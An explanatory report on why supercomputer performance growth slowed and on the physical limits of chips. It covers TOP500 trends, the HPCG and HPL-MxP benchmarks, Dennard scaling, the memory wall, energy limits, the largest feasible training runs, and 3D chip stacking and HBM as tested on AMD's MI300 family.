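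Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, by far the fewest since the list began, according to TOP500 (2026). There had been 44 in June and 45 the previous November. In the first half of 2001, faster machines pushed 132 systems off the list. The highest-ranked new system was South Korea's HANGANG, at No. 12 with 342.6 petaflops, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

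The list's combined performance rose by about 4 percent in six months. It had risen 25 percent in the previous six months, but LineShine alone accounted for 2.2 of the 3.7 exaflops added then. A machine now needs 2.857 petaflops to make the list, 7.3 percent more than in June and nearly three times the performance that put Roadrunner first in 2008.

### Why the leading machines slowed down

Machines missing from the list are an obvious possible explanation. China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois do not submit results, according to The Next Platform (2025). *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing* (Morgan, 2026) names two unlisted Chinese systems, OceanLight, with a peak of about 1.5 exaflops, and Tianhe-3A, with 2.05. LineShine is the first large Chinese system to appear on the list in years. The number of Chinese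 systems listed fell from 47 in June 2025 (Shilov, *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500*) to 18 by November 2026, when there were 163 American ones (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026).

These absences distort the national totals, but they cannot explain the slowdown. If the leading score had kept growing as it did from 1993 to 2013, it would have reached about 245 exaflops by November 2026. Both of Morgan's unlisted machines have lower peaks than LineShine. The 200,000 H100-class chips in the AI cluster Colossus have a combined 64-bit peak of about 13 exaflops. Microsoft's Eagle, an H100 system at No. 7, reaches 66 percent of its peak on HPL. At the same percentage, Colossus would score about 9 exaflops, which is four times LineShine's score but less than a twentieth of 245 exaflops.

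Power set a much tighter limit. Even with the efficiency of KAIROS, which leads in HPL performance per watt, a machine sustaining 245 exaflops would need 3.3 gigawatts, about 80 times as much as LineShine. At the rate of efficiency gains that Prieto and colleagues found for supercomputers, speed could have doubled about every 27 months with no increase in power use. The leading machines have doubled in speed at about that rate since 2013, but the match is partly a coincidence because they have differed in both power use and efficiency.

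Morgan blames budgets much more than technology, but the slower fall in computing costs was at least as important as reluctance to spend. The fall in GPU costs that Coyle and Hampton measured after 2015 was enough to raise speed by only 1.2× a year on a constant budget. Laboratories could have bought larger machines, as AI companies have done. To keep up the old pace of 1.94× a year, though, they would have had to increase spending about 1.6× a year, or several hundredfold over thirteen years, which no public research programme could have sustained.

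According to 翁's report, TOP500's organisers say growth has moved to "AI factories" and from capability systems, built to run one very large problem, to capacity systems, which serve many jobs and users. This shift may well explain why so few new machines appeared in 2026, since AI companies now buy a lot of hardware and seldom submit scores. It explains the longer slowdown less well, because that slowdown began around 2013, years before AI companies bought chips on a similar scale. The organisers' view is also an inference, because the list does not record where chips outside the submitted machines went.

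Morgan leaves out many listed systems at cloud and telecommunications companies because, in his view, they do no real scientific computing. Excluding them changes the total and the number of new entries much more than it changes the growth of the leading score.

### HPCG and the limits of memory

HPL favours fast arithmetic because it reuses each number many times, which many scientific programs cannot do. A model of the weather or of a bridge divides space into a grid, and each equation connects a point only with its neighbours, so nearly all the coefficients are zero. The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) solves a system of this type by starting with a guess and improving it repeatedly. In each pass over the system, it uses each coefficient for only one multiplication and one addition before the processor needs the next.

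A coefficient occupies 8 bytes, and the label giving its position typically takes another 4, so the computer must fetch about 6 bytes for every operation. By that estimate, LineShine's HPCG score of 22.00 petaflops means it moves about 130 petabytes a second, or about 3 terabytes a second for each processor. Its arithmetic units could handle a hundred times as many operations, but they spend most of the run waiting for data.

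The HPCG scores in this table come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026). HPL-MxP is the mixed-precision test.

| Machine | HPL (exaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as share of HPL | HPL-MxP (exaflops) | HPL-MxP relative to HPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 22.00 | 1.0% | 7.92 | 3.6× |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 17.41 | 1.0% | 16.7 | 9.2× |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 14.05 | 1.0% | 11.4 | 8.4× |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 5.61 | 0.6% | 11.6 | 11.5× |
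| Fugaku | 0.442 | 16.00 | 3.6% | 2.0 | 4.5× |
| CHIE-4 | 0.135 | 3.76 | 2.8% | 3.3 | 24.4× |

Fugaku led the TOP500 in 2020 and 2021. LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but only 37 percent faster on HPCG. Programs that behave like HPCG have therefore gained far less from the machines of the past five years than the ranking suggests. Most real programs would fall somewhere between the two tests.

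### Low-precision chips and scientific work

HPL-MxP solves the same type of equations as HPL, but it starts with a low-precision answer and refines it. The same method can find 1/7 from a rough value of 0.14. Multiplying 0.14 by 7 gives 0.98, which is 0.02 too small. Multiplying that error by the rough value gives a correction of 0.0028, which improves the answer to 0.1428. A second round gives 0.142856, against a true value of about 0.142857. Each round adds about two correct digits, provided the computer calculates the error accurately.

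Eliminating the unknowns from a system of n equations takes about 2n³/3 operations, and the computer does this once, in low precision. Each correction takes only a few times n² operations, so doing the sensitive parts in 64 bits adds little time. The method can fail when small changes in the coefficients cause large changes in the solution, because the rough answer may then be too far off for the corrections to converge.

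How much faster a machine runs HPL-MxP than HPL depends on its chips. CHIE-4, which SoftBank built in Japan from Nvidia's B200 AI chips, ranked 21st on HPL in June 2026. It runs HPL-MxP 24.4 times as fast and ranks seventh on that benchmark, ahead of Fugaku. Nvidia's B300 devotes even less hardware to 64-bit arithmetic. Laboratories that buy the newest AI chips therefore get very little 64-bit hardware, and their programmers have to find ways to use the lower-precision hardware.

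One way is to emulate 64-bit arithmetic by building long products from short ones. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, a person can split the first number into 12 and 34 and the second into 56 and 78. The four small products are 12 × 56 = 672, 12 × 78 = 936, 34 × 56 = 1,904 and 34 × 78 = 2,652. Shifting each to its proper place and adding gives the exact product, 6,720,000 + 93,600 + 190,400 + 2,652 = 7,006,652. The Ozaki scheme, named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki, does this for whole matrices.

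A rough calculation shows why this can be faster on an AI chip. The 53 binary digits of a 64-bit number fit into eight slices of seven digits, which makes 64 pairs of slices to multiply. The program can skip 28 of these pairs because they affect only digits at the edge of the required precision. The other 36 run on the chip's 16-bit units, which add up the results in 32-bit format. With slices this short, the units can add about a thousand products without rounding. At the B300's 16-bit peak of 2,500 teraflops, doing 36 multiplications per result limits the speed to about 69 teraflops. That is slightly more than the H100's 64-bit peak and over 50 times the B300's own. Actual speeds are lower because the chip also has to split the inputs and combine the products.

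Emulation suits large matrix multiplications, in which the chip splits each number once and then uses the slices many times. It does little for programs like HPCG, which use each number only once or twice. But the speed of those programs depends mostly on memory, and AI chips have very fast memory. CHIE-4 has less than a third of the HPL score of Alps, a Swiss machine with older Nvidia chips, but scores slightly higher on HPCG.

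The programs that could slow down the most on a B300 do a lot of 64-bit arithmetic on each number they fetch from memory, but not as matrix multiplications. Combustion simulations, for example, can spend much of their time calculating the rates of many chemical reactions at every point in the flame. The speed of such programs depends mainly on arithmetic rather than memory, and they can't use the matrix units efficiently. They will run far more slowly on a B300 than on an H100 unless their developers can show that shorter numbers are accurate enough.

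## The physics that sped chips up and the limits it sets

Clock speeds rose with each new generation of chips until the early 2000s and then stalled. Both the rise and the stall follow from how a transistor's size, voltage and heat depend on one another.

### Dennard scaling

A transistor is a switch. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between the other two. To switch the next transistor in a circuit, that current has to charge the next gate and the wire leading to it. Their capacitance is the amount of charge they hold per volt.

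In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers divide a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor, k. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reproduces their results and gives 1.4 as the typical value of k between chip generations.

| Quantity | Multiplied by | With k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 |
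| Voltage (V), current (I) and capacitance (C) | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Switching time, CV/I | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Energy per switch, proportional to CV² | 1/k³ | 0.36 |
| Power per transistor, VI | 1/k² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1 |

A transistor's switching time is the charge it must deliver, capacitance times voltage, divided by its current. When its dimensions and voltage shrink by a factor of k, the charge falls by a factor of k² and the current by k, so the transistor switches k times faster. Its power falls by a factor of k², but k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip gives off no more heat than before. With k at about 1.4, each generation offered twice as many transistors running 1.4 times as fast, or 2.8 times as much switching for the same power.

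Real chips got hotter anyway, because designers raised clock speeds faster than transistors improved. They divided each instruction into more, shorter steps, as in the Cray-1's pipeline. A clock tick lasted 60 to 90 basic gate delays in the late 1980s but only 12 to 25 by 2003–2004. This raised clock speeds roughly fourfold beyond the gain from faster transistors, but designers could not repeat it because each step has to contain some work. By then, processors used close to 130 watts, about the most heat that air cooling can remove.

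### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current. An energy barrier holds the electrons back, but heat gives them a range of energies, and a few always have enough to get over it. The height of the barrier depends on the threshold voltage, V_th, at which the transistor turns on. The leakage follows

leakage current ∝ e^(−V_th / (1.3 × V_T))

where V_T, the thermal voltage, is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. In a hot chip, leakage rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that engineers take off the threshold.

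Threshold voltages were once around 800 millivolts, and leakage was too small to matter. Lowering the threshold to 300 millivolts would multiply leakage by about 100,000. By the 90-nanometre generation of the early 2000s, leakage had become a noticeable part of a chip's power. Shrinking the transistor doesn't change the thermal voltage, which depends only on temperature. Cooling the chip would help, but the benefit is usually too small to justify refrigeration. Manufacturers therefore nearly stopped lowering the threshold. They also had to keep the supply voltage well above it, since transistors switch slowly when the two are close.

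With the voltage fixed, the energy per switch falls by a factor of k instead of k³. A new transistor running 1.4 times as fast then uses as much power as the old one, and a chip with twice as many of them needs twice the power. On a fixed power budget, the performance gain per generation drops from 2.8-fold to 1.4-fold. A keynote speaker quoted by insideHPC put the actual gain at about 1.3-fold.

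Clock speeds stopped rising almost at once. Intel's Pentium 4 eventually reached 3.8 GHz, according to ADMIN Magazine's *A Brief History of Supercomputers*, but the dual-core chips that Intel and AMD introduced in May 2005 ran at no more than 3.2 GHz. The speed of a single processor grew by over 50 percent a year until about 2004, according to the National Research Council's *A History of Computer Performance* (2011), and has grown much more slowly since.

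### More cores, matrix units and shorter numbers

Dual-core chips made sense because faster cores use more energy for the same work. In Intel's designs from the i486 to the Pentium 4, power consumption rose in proportion to performance^1.73, after adjusting for better transistors, so a core with half the performance needs only 0.5^1.73, or 30 percent, of the power. Two such cores can do as much work as the original for 60 percent of the power, provided the program can use both.

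Even a simple core spends most of its energy on things other than arithmetic. In a set of slides, the Intel engineer Shekhar Borkar (2013) attributed about 100 of a one-teraflop machine's 3,000 watts to arithmetic and 2,500 to decoding instructions, translating memory addresses, power-supply losses and other overhead. Horowitz (2014), a Stanford engineer, concluded that further gains would require specialised hardware.

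A matrix unit reduces this overhead by doing many operations for each instruction. Multiplying two blocks of 16 × 16 numbers takes 4,096 multiplications, each followed by an addition, but the unit reads only 512 numbers and uses each one 16 times. In 2017 Nvidia added matrix units to its graphics chips, which already had many simple arithmetic units because the colour of one pixel seldom depends on that of the next. Google's TPUs consist mostly of matrix units.

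Arithmetic on shorter numbers uses less energy and needs smaller circuits. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) credits the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with making AI chips more than ten times faster. Smaller circuits alone would not give that much, and much of the gain probably came from the matrix units introduced at the same time.

Neural networks benefit from all three changes. A layer of a language model multiplies a matrix of parameters by a matrix of numbers representing the tokens, and every entry in the result is a separate sum that a different core can calculate. These multiplications take up nearly all the computing time. In a model that represents each token by about 10,000 numbers, a layer does on the order of 100 million multiplications per token but only tens of thousands of other operations. Low precision does little harm because each sum has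 thousands of terms. A climate model's work can also be split across many cores, but it can make little use of matrix units or short numbers.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Amdahl's law, which explains why slow arithmetic on single numbers hurt the STAR-100, also limits the gain from extra processors, because they help only with work that a program can divide among them. If a fraction s of a job is serial, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before, the law gives the speed-up from N processors as

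speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5 percent of a job must run serially, 20 processors can run it 10.3 times as fast as one, 100 can run it 16.8 times as fast, and 1,000 can run it 19.6 times as fast. The limit, however many processors are used, is 1/0.05 = 20 times. In a talk on future processors, the computer architect John Hennessy argued that this limit, known as Amdahl's law, had ended the "easy" era of adding cores. In his 2020 slides, he did not extend this point to machines built for one kind of program.

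John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories replied in 1988 that people with a bigger machine usually solve a bigger problem. Suppose a simulation takes 100 minutes on one processor, 5 of them serial. On 1,000 processors it would take 5.1 minutes. A scientist willing to wait 100 minutes could instead make the grid finer until the parallel part is 1,000 times as large. One processor would need 95,005 minutes for this larger problem and 1,000 processors would need 100, so the speed-up is about 950.

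Gustafson's argument requires the serial part of a job to stay small as the problem grows. It does in HPL, where LineShine runs 13.8 million cores at 80 percent of their peak speed. Even if serial work caused all of the lost speed, it could make up only about one part in 55 million of the job. In AI training, larger models bring more parallel work, but they also need more sequential steps, which eventually become a problem.

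### The memory wall

Gholami and colleagues report that the peak arithmetic speed of server chips rose 60,000-fold over 20 years, tripling every two years. Over the same period, the bandwidth of their main memory (DRAM) rose 100-fold, or 1.6-fold every two years, and the bandwidth of the links between chips rose 30-fold.

William Wulf and Sally McKee predicted this "memory wall" in 1995. Processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. If 20 percent of data requests have to go to DRAM instead, and each of those takes longer than five operations, the processor spends more time waiting than calculating, and faster arithmetic no longer helps.

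The H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 8-bit floating-point operations a second but read only 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second from memory, so it must do about 600 operations on each byte to run at full speed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that square matrices must have about 900 rows and columns to reach that ratio. Training easily meets this condition because the chip applies each parameter to thousands of tokens at once.

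Writing text for a single user leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. The model produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read every parameter from memory for each one. With 70 billion 8-bit parameters, an H100 needs 21 milliseconds to read them and 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so it can produce at most 48 tokens a second and uses 0.3 percent of its peak arithmetic speed. When the chip serves several hundred users together, each reading of the parameters serves them all and the arithmetic takes about as long as the reading, though each user's conversation adds more data to read.

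Gholami and colleagues measured the effect on an Intel processor. They compared GPT-2, which generates text token by token, with BERT-Base, a model of almost the same size that processes a whole passage at once. The two did about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took far longer because it fetched much more data. The test used one request at a time, which is the worst case for GPT-2.

Memory remains a bottleneck in current designs. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a plan for the next decade of AI hardware, calls the memory wall "a perennial challenge" and recommends 3D integration, including memory stacked close to the processor.

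### The energy cost of moving a number

Fetching data also takes much more energy than calculating with it. In Borkar's breakdown, an operation took 100 picojoules (10^−12 joules) and a byte from memory 1,500, so fetching one 64-bit number cost as much as 120 operations. More recent figures come from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. (CMOS is the standard type of chip circuit.)

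| Action | Energy in picojoules | Relative to the operation |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | 0.15 | 1 |
| Moving a 16-bit number across a chip | 10 | 64 |
| Fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM | 80 | 530 |

If an H100 fetched one new number from DRAM for every operation at its 16-bit peak rate, memory alone would use 79 kilowatts, while the whole chip is designed to use 0.7 kilowatts.

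Most of this energy goes into wires. Memory cells need little more energy to switch than logic circuits do, according to IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine (2015). A wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, which has barely changed since 2007 even though transistors have shrunk. Charging one centimetre of wire to 0.7 volts takes ½CV², or about 0.5 picojoules, three times as much as a 16-bit operation.

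Amdahl's law applies to energy too. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) estimates that memory uses well over half of a computer's power. Even if its arithmetic units used no energy, such a computer would therefore be less than twice as efficient. Larger gains depend on shortening the distance data travels or using each number more times once it arrives.

### How efficient chips can become

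The best-known physical limit on computing comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = k_B × T × ln 2

of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Erasure turns two possible states into one, and by the second law of thermodynamics the lost disorder has to reappear in the surroundings. At room temperature the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A 16-bit operation today takes about 50 million times as much, though it also erases many bits.

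The limit is firm for circuits that erase information, as nearly all existing ones do. It doesn't apply to reversible circuits, which keep enough information to run backwards and can recover most of their energy. Nobody has built a competitive reversible computer. The engineer Erik DeBenedictis suggested a direct test of the limit in *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), an interview by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk. He thought that measuring a circuit that works with less than k_B × T of energy would refute every theory of an unavoidable limit.

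Ho and colleagues estimated a more practical limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary chips. Switching a transistor reliably takes roughly 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum energy, because random heat would flip a switch that used less. They then estimated how many transistors must switch for one 4-bit operation. A bare multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which a tenth switch at a time, so the lowest figure is 30. Control circuits could raise it to 3,000. They also added the energy for charging the wires, with voltages between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. In the middle of these ranges, the wires and transistors use about the same amount of energy.

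Random draws from all these ranges gave a central estimate of the limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit operation uses numbers with four times as many digits and should take about 16 times as much energy, so its limit is about 2.9 × 10^14 per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, which left room for about a 200-fold improvement. If efficiency kept growing at 1.34× a year, the rate for leading AI supercomputers, chips would reach the limit in about 18 years, or around 2040.

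This ceiling is much less firm than Landauer's. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The estimate covers digital chips that store information as electric charge, discard the energy of each switch and keep memory separate from logic, so a different design could exceed it. Ho and colleagues also counted only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit, so a machine that often fetches data from DRAM would level off well below the ceiling.

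Efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. Even free chips would have cut the total only 11-fold. Free chips and the full 200-fold efficiency gain together would cut it about 2,300-fold, or more if electricity became cheaper.

### How large a training run can become

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a single training run could be if it had to finish in three months, using any number of chips. In each step of training, the chips process a batch of tokens and adjust the model's parameters before starting on the next batch. Bigger batches mean fewer steps, but beyond a certain size, extra tokens barely improve the adjustment. Within a step, the model's layers have to run one after another.

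These delays set an absolute limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 100 blocks of layers, batches of 4 million tokens, and at least 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication, including communication between chips. About half of those 9 microseconds is a minimum delay they measured on Nvidia's A100.

1. Each block needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two waits of the same length in the backward pass. A step takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds.
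2. Three months have room for 2.2 billion such steps, or 8.8 × 10^15 tokens.
3. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that a 2022 DeepMind study found most efficient, the model has 4.4 × 10^14 parameters.
4. The 6ND rule gives 6 × 4.4 × 10^14 × 8.8 × 10^15 ≈ 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

That is 40,000 times the training compute of Grok 4. Long before that point, chips would spend much of their time waiting for data. Dividing a matrix multiplication among eight chips by halving each of its three dimensions leaves each chip with an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data. So as more chips share the work, each does less arithmetic per number it receives. In simulations of H100 clusters, efficiency began to fall noticeably at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, 40 times Grok 4's total. If training compute grows 5× a year, it would reach that level a little over two years after Grok 4.

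Better hardware would move this point, as further simulations showed.

| H100 cluster | Largest efficient three-month run, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Standard | 2 × 10^28 |
| Delays cut tenfold | 1 × 10^29 |
| Fastest links between all chips | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that engineers could achieve both. Changes in the training method might matter more. The limit set by delays grows with the square of the batch size and the square of the training time, so doubling the batch size would allow four times the compute. The baseline assumes that the useful batch size rises with the sixth root of training compute. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found something closer to the cube root, and with their formula efficiency starts to fall at 3 × 10^33 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^28. This ceiling is the least certain because the range is so wide.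 The simulations also ignore chip failures, which become frequent in clusters of millions of chips.

Cost would probably limit the largest runs first. At September 2024 rental prices for H100s, a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars. A run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would cost more than $20 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford, so they may well face the bandwidth problem.

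## Tests of 3D chip stacking

Moving data takes more energy than arithmetic mainly because the wires are long. 3D stacking, which places chips on top of one another, shortens some of those wires from centimetres to a fraction of a millimetre. It also makes room for many more wires, because two chips can connect across their whole surface instead of only along their edges.

### How the layers connect

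A through-silicon via (TSV) is a vertical metal wire that runs through a chip. To make one, manufacturers etch a narrow hole into the silicon, line it with insulation, fill it with copper and grind away the back of the wafer until the copper shows. A standard wafer is almost 0.8 millimetres thick, so grinding removes most of it. In *The Future of electronic systems* (2026), Eric Beyne of the Belgian research centre imec shows a stack of 16 chips with vias 50 micrometres (µm) deep and 5 µm across.

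Microbumps, tiny dots of solder, join the vias of one chip to the pads of the next. Solder spreads when it melts, so bumps placed too close together can touch and cause a short circuit.

*2nd Generation 3D V-Cache™ Enablement* (Alam, Mandalapu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chip designer AMD uses hybrid bonding, which needs no solder. Each surface consists of copper pads set very slightly below the surrounding oxide, a glass-like insulator. At room temperature, the two oxide surfaces stick together through weak hydrogen bonds. Heating turns these into strong chemical bonds, and the copper pads fuse across the gap between them.

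If connections are s micrometres apart on a square grid, one square millimetre holds (1,000/s)² of them, so halving the spacing quadruples their number.

| Connection | Spacing | Connections per mm² | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microbumps under AMD's MI300A | 35 µm | 820 | Product |
| Microbumps in imec's 16-chip stack | 20 µm | 2,500 | Research |
| Hybrid bonds in AMD's V-Cache and MI300A | 9 µm | 12,000 | Product |
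| Hybrid bonds, separate chips placed on a wafer | 2 µm | 250,000 | Research |
| Hybrid bonds, whole wafer to whole wafer | 0.2 µm | 25 million | Research |

Beyne says imec's research is five to ten years ahead of industry, so the last two rows are weak evidence of what a buyer can get before 2030.

Bandwidth is the number of wires multiplied by the data rate of each. If every hybrid bond in one square millimetre of an AMD chip carried data at a modest 1 gigabit per second, together they would move about 1.5 terabytes per second, though many of the bonds carry power instead.

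Shorter wires also save energy because they have less capacitance to charge. At 2 picofarads per centimetre, a 2-centimetre wire between neighbouring chips has a capacitance of 4 picofarads, and a 50 µm wire would have 0.01 picofarads. A real via is thicker than ordinary wiring, so it has several times that capacitance, but still only a small fraction of the long wire's. Short wires also need much less of the circuitry that cleans up signals on long ones. *Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision* (Smith, Loh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the links between adjacent chips in AMD's MI300A, which run sideways over very short distances, use 0.4 picojoules per bit. Ho and colleagues estimate that fetching a bit from DRAM takes about 5 picojoules.

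### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most mature use of stacking in AI hardware. Each stack contains 4 to 16 DRAM chips on top of a control chip, joined by through-silicon vias and microbumps. The stack sits beside the processor on an interposer, a slab of silicon with fine wiring. Engineers call this arrangement 2.5D because the memory is stacked but its link to the processor runs sideways.

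An ordinary memory module has 64 data wires, and an HBM stack has 1,024 or more. Having so many wires is practical only because they are so short and fine. At 9.2 gigabits per second per wire, the module delivers 74 gigabytes per second and a 1,024-wire stack delivers 1,180.

The table shows five steps in HBM's development. The standards body JEDEC published the HBM4 specification in April 2025. The bandwidth figure for the updated HBM2 comes from TechPowerUp, the one for HBM3 from Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*, and the one for HBM3E from Siemens (2026).

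| Generation | Data wires | Gigabits per second per wire | Terabytes per second per stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 1,024 | 1 | 0.13 |
| HBM2, updated | 1,024 | 2.4 | 0.31 |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 0.82 |
| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.2–9.8 | 1.2 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8 | 2.0 |

Bandwidth per stack rose 16-fold in the twelve years from the first HBM standard in 2013 to HBM4, or 1.26× a year. Gholami and colleagues found the same rate for the main memory of server chips over two decades. HBM has therefore kept memory bandwidth growing at its long-run rate, which is too slow to close the gap with arithmetic speed, which tripled every two years. Some HBM4 parts may be faster than the standard requires. Siemens lists speeds of up to 12.8 gigabits per second per wire, which would give 3.3 terabytes per second per stack.

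### Operations per byte: a worked example

Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use a simple ratio to tell whether memory or arithmetic limits a chip:

critical intensity = peak FLOP/s ÷ memory bandwidth in bytes per second

AMD's MI300X has a peak speed of 1,307 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, and its eight HBM3 memory stacks supply 5.3 terabytes per second. To run at full speed, it must therefore do about 247 operations (1,307 / 5.3) for each byte it reads from memory.

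A language model writing text performs 2 FLOP per token for each 2-byte (16-bit) parameter, or one FLOP per byte. The chip must therefore process about 247 tokens at once, usually for different users, before arithmetic limits its speed. The next table changes only the MI300X's eight memory stacks and keeps its arithmetic speed the same. The last column gives the maximum speed for a single user of a model with 70 billion parameters, which fill 140 gigabytes.

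| Memory | Terabytes per second | Operations per byte | Tokens per second, one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3, as sold | 5.3 | 247 | 38 |
| HBM3E | 9.6 | 136 | 69 |
| HBM4 | 16.4 | 80 | 117 |

HBM4 would triple the speed for one user without adding arithmetic units. It would speed up training much less, because training reuses each parameter far more often.

Chip designers have not let the ratio fall like this. Nvidia's H100 needs 295 operations per byte at 16 bits. The later B300's HBM3E memory provides 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, but the chip can also do 2.5 times as much arithmetic as the H100, so it needs 312.

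Taller stacks also add capacity. As a model generates text, it stores data about the conversation so far in a key-value cache, which it reads again for every new token. Patel and Singh calculate that for Llama 3 70B, a conversation of 128,000 tokens needs 43 gigabytes of cache on top of the 140 gigabytes for the parameters. The MI300X has 192 gigabytes, enough for the model and one such conversation. Eight of the largest HBM4 stacks, at 64 gigabytes each, would hold the model and eight such conversations.

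### Cache and processors on top of other chips

AMD's 3D V-Cache stacks a chip of SRAM, the fast memory used for caches, directly on a processor. According to StatNano (2022), the added chip tripled the processor's largest cache and added only four clock cycles, about a nanosecond, to its access time. AMD's engineers had ruled out putting the extra memory beside the processor because the data would have taken too long to arrive. Games ran 15 percent faster on average, though the benefit depends on whether a program's data fits in the larger cache.

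The second generation stacks a cache made with a 7-nanometre process on a processor made with a newer 5-nanometre one. The cache is SRAM, which has been shrinking more slowly than logic, so AMD gains little by making it with the newest and most expensive process. The bonds survived 2,500 cycles of heating and cooling and 1,000 hours of storage at high temperature. Alam and colleagues show games running 10 to 25 percent faster than on the first generation, but the processor was also new, so the gain can't be credited to stacking.

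The MI300A goes further and stacks the processors themselves. AMD had wanted such a chip for Frontier, the first exascale supercomputer, and studied a version that stacked memory on graphics chips, and those on a wiring chip of more than 400 square millimetres. Smith and colleagues write that assembly would have taken too long to perfect and that no cooling system of the time could have removed the heat. Frontier used separate processors instead, and the stacked design was used later in El Capitan, which has 44,544 MI300As.

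Each MI300A has two levels of active silicon. Four chips at the bottom handle memory traffic and hold a 256-megabyte cache. Hybrid bonds connect them to nine chips above, six for graphics-style computing and three with ordinary processor cores. The assembly sits on an interposer with eight HBM stacks around it. Excluding memory, the MI300A contains about 146 billion transistors. That is far more than fit on one chip, because the machines that print circuits can expose only about 800 square millimetres at a time.

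In AMD's MI300A, the hottest chips are on top, next to the cooler, so their power has to come up through the chips below. A regular grid of through-silicon vias delivers more than 1.5 amperes per square millimetre, and AMD's engineers reshaped the blocks of cache to fit between the rows of vias. The cache can supply up to 17 terabytes per second, three times as much as the high-bandwidth memory. AMD can replace the three processor chips with two more graphics chips to make the MI300X.

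### What tests of the MI300 family found

In independent tests, the usable memory bandwidth of AMD's MI300A was well below its peak of 5.3 terabytes per second. Wahlgren, Schieffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting CPU-GPU Unified Physical Memory on AMD MI300A APUs*, measured 3.5 to 3.6 terabytes per second with a standard test that streams through long arrays, but only 1.8 to 2.2 when the program reserved its memory in other common ways. *Comparing CPU and GPU compute of PERMANOVA on MI300A* (2025) reports about 3.0 for a similar test. In November 2026, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, in *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X*, measured 3.24 when copying data, 61 percent of the peak.

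Stacked main memory (HBM) delivers a great deal of data at once, but each request still takes hundreds of clock cycles. Wahlgren and colleagues found that the graphics cores waited 333 to 350 nanoseconds for data from HBM and 205 to 218 nanoseconds for data from the stacked cache.

In most machines the ordinary processor and the graphics processor have separate memories, so programs keep two copies of their data and spend time moving it back and forth. On the MI300A the two processors share one memory. In tests, six scientific programs rewritten to use the shared memory ran about as fast as before or faster and used up to 44 percent less memory.

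Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran compared the MI300A with its predecessor, the MI250X, which has HBM but no stacked processors. Their power limits were nearly the same, at 550 watts for the MI300A and 560 watts for the MI250X.

| Measured result | MI250X | MI300A | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit matrix multiplication, teraflops | 273 | 566 | 2.1× |
| 64-bit matrix multiplication, teraflops | 50.7 | 69.4 | 1.4× |
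| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 2.34 | 3.24 | 1.4× |

In the 16-bit test, the MI300A reached 58 percent of its peak performance, compared with 71 percent for the MI250X. On a simpler test that needed no data from memory, the MI300A reached only 84 percent. Its arithmetic units worked at full capacity in every clock cycle, but the clock ran below its top speed, probably to stay within the power limit.

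AMD's own comparison is more favourable. Smith and colleagues report that OpenFOAM, a fluid-dynamics program, ran 2.75 times as fast on the MI300A as on the MI250X. OpenFOAM gains unusually much from shared memory because it moves a lot of data between the CPU and GPU when their memories are separate. The two machines also ran different versions of AMD's software.

Software also had a large effect in AMD's test of the MI300X. When both chips ran the same open-source program, the MI300X answered requests to a 70-billion-parameter model more than twice as fast as a rival GPU. Its lead fell to 30 percent when the rival GPU ran software written specifically for that GPU. In *Introducing Milabench* (2024), the MI300X matched Nvidia's H100 on a synthetic 16-bit test but trailed it when training real models.

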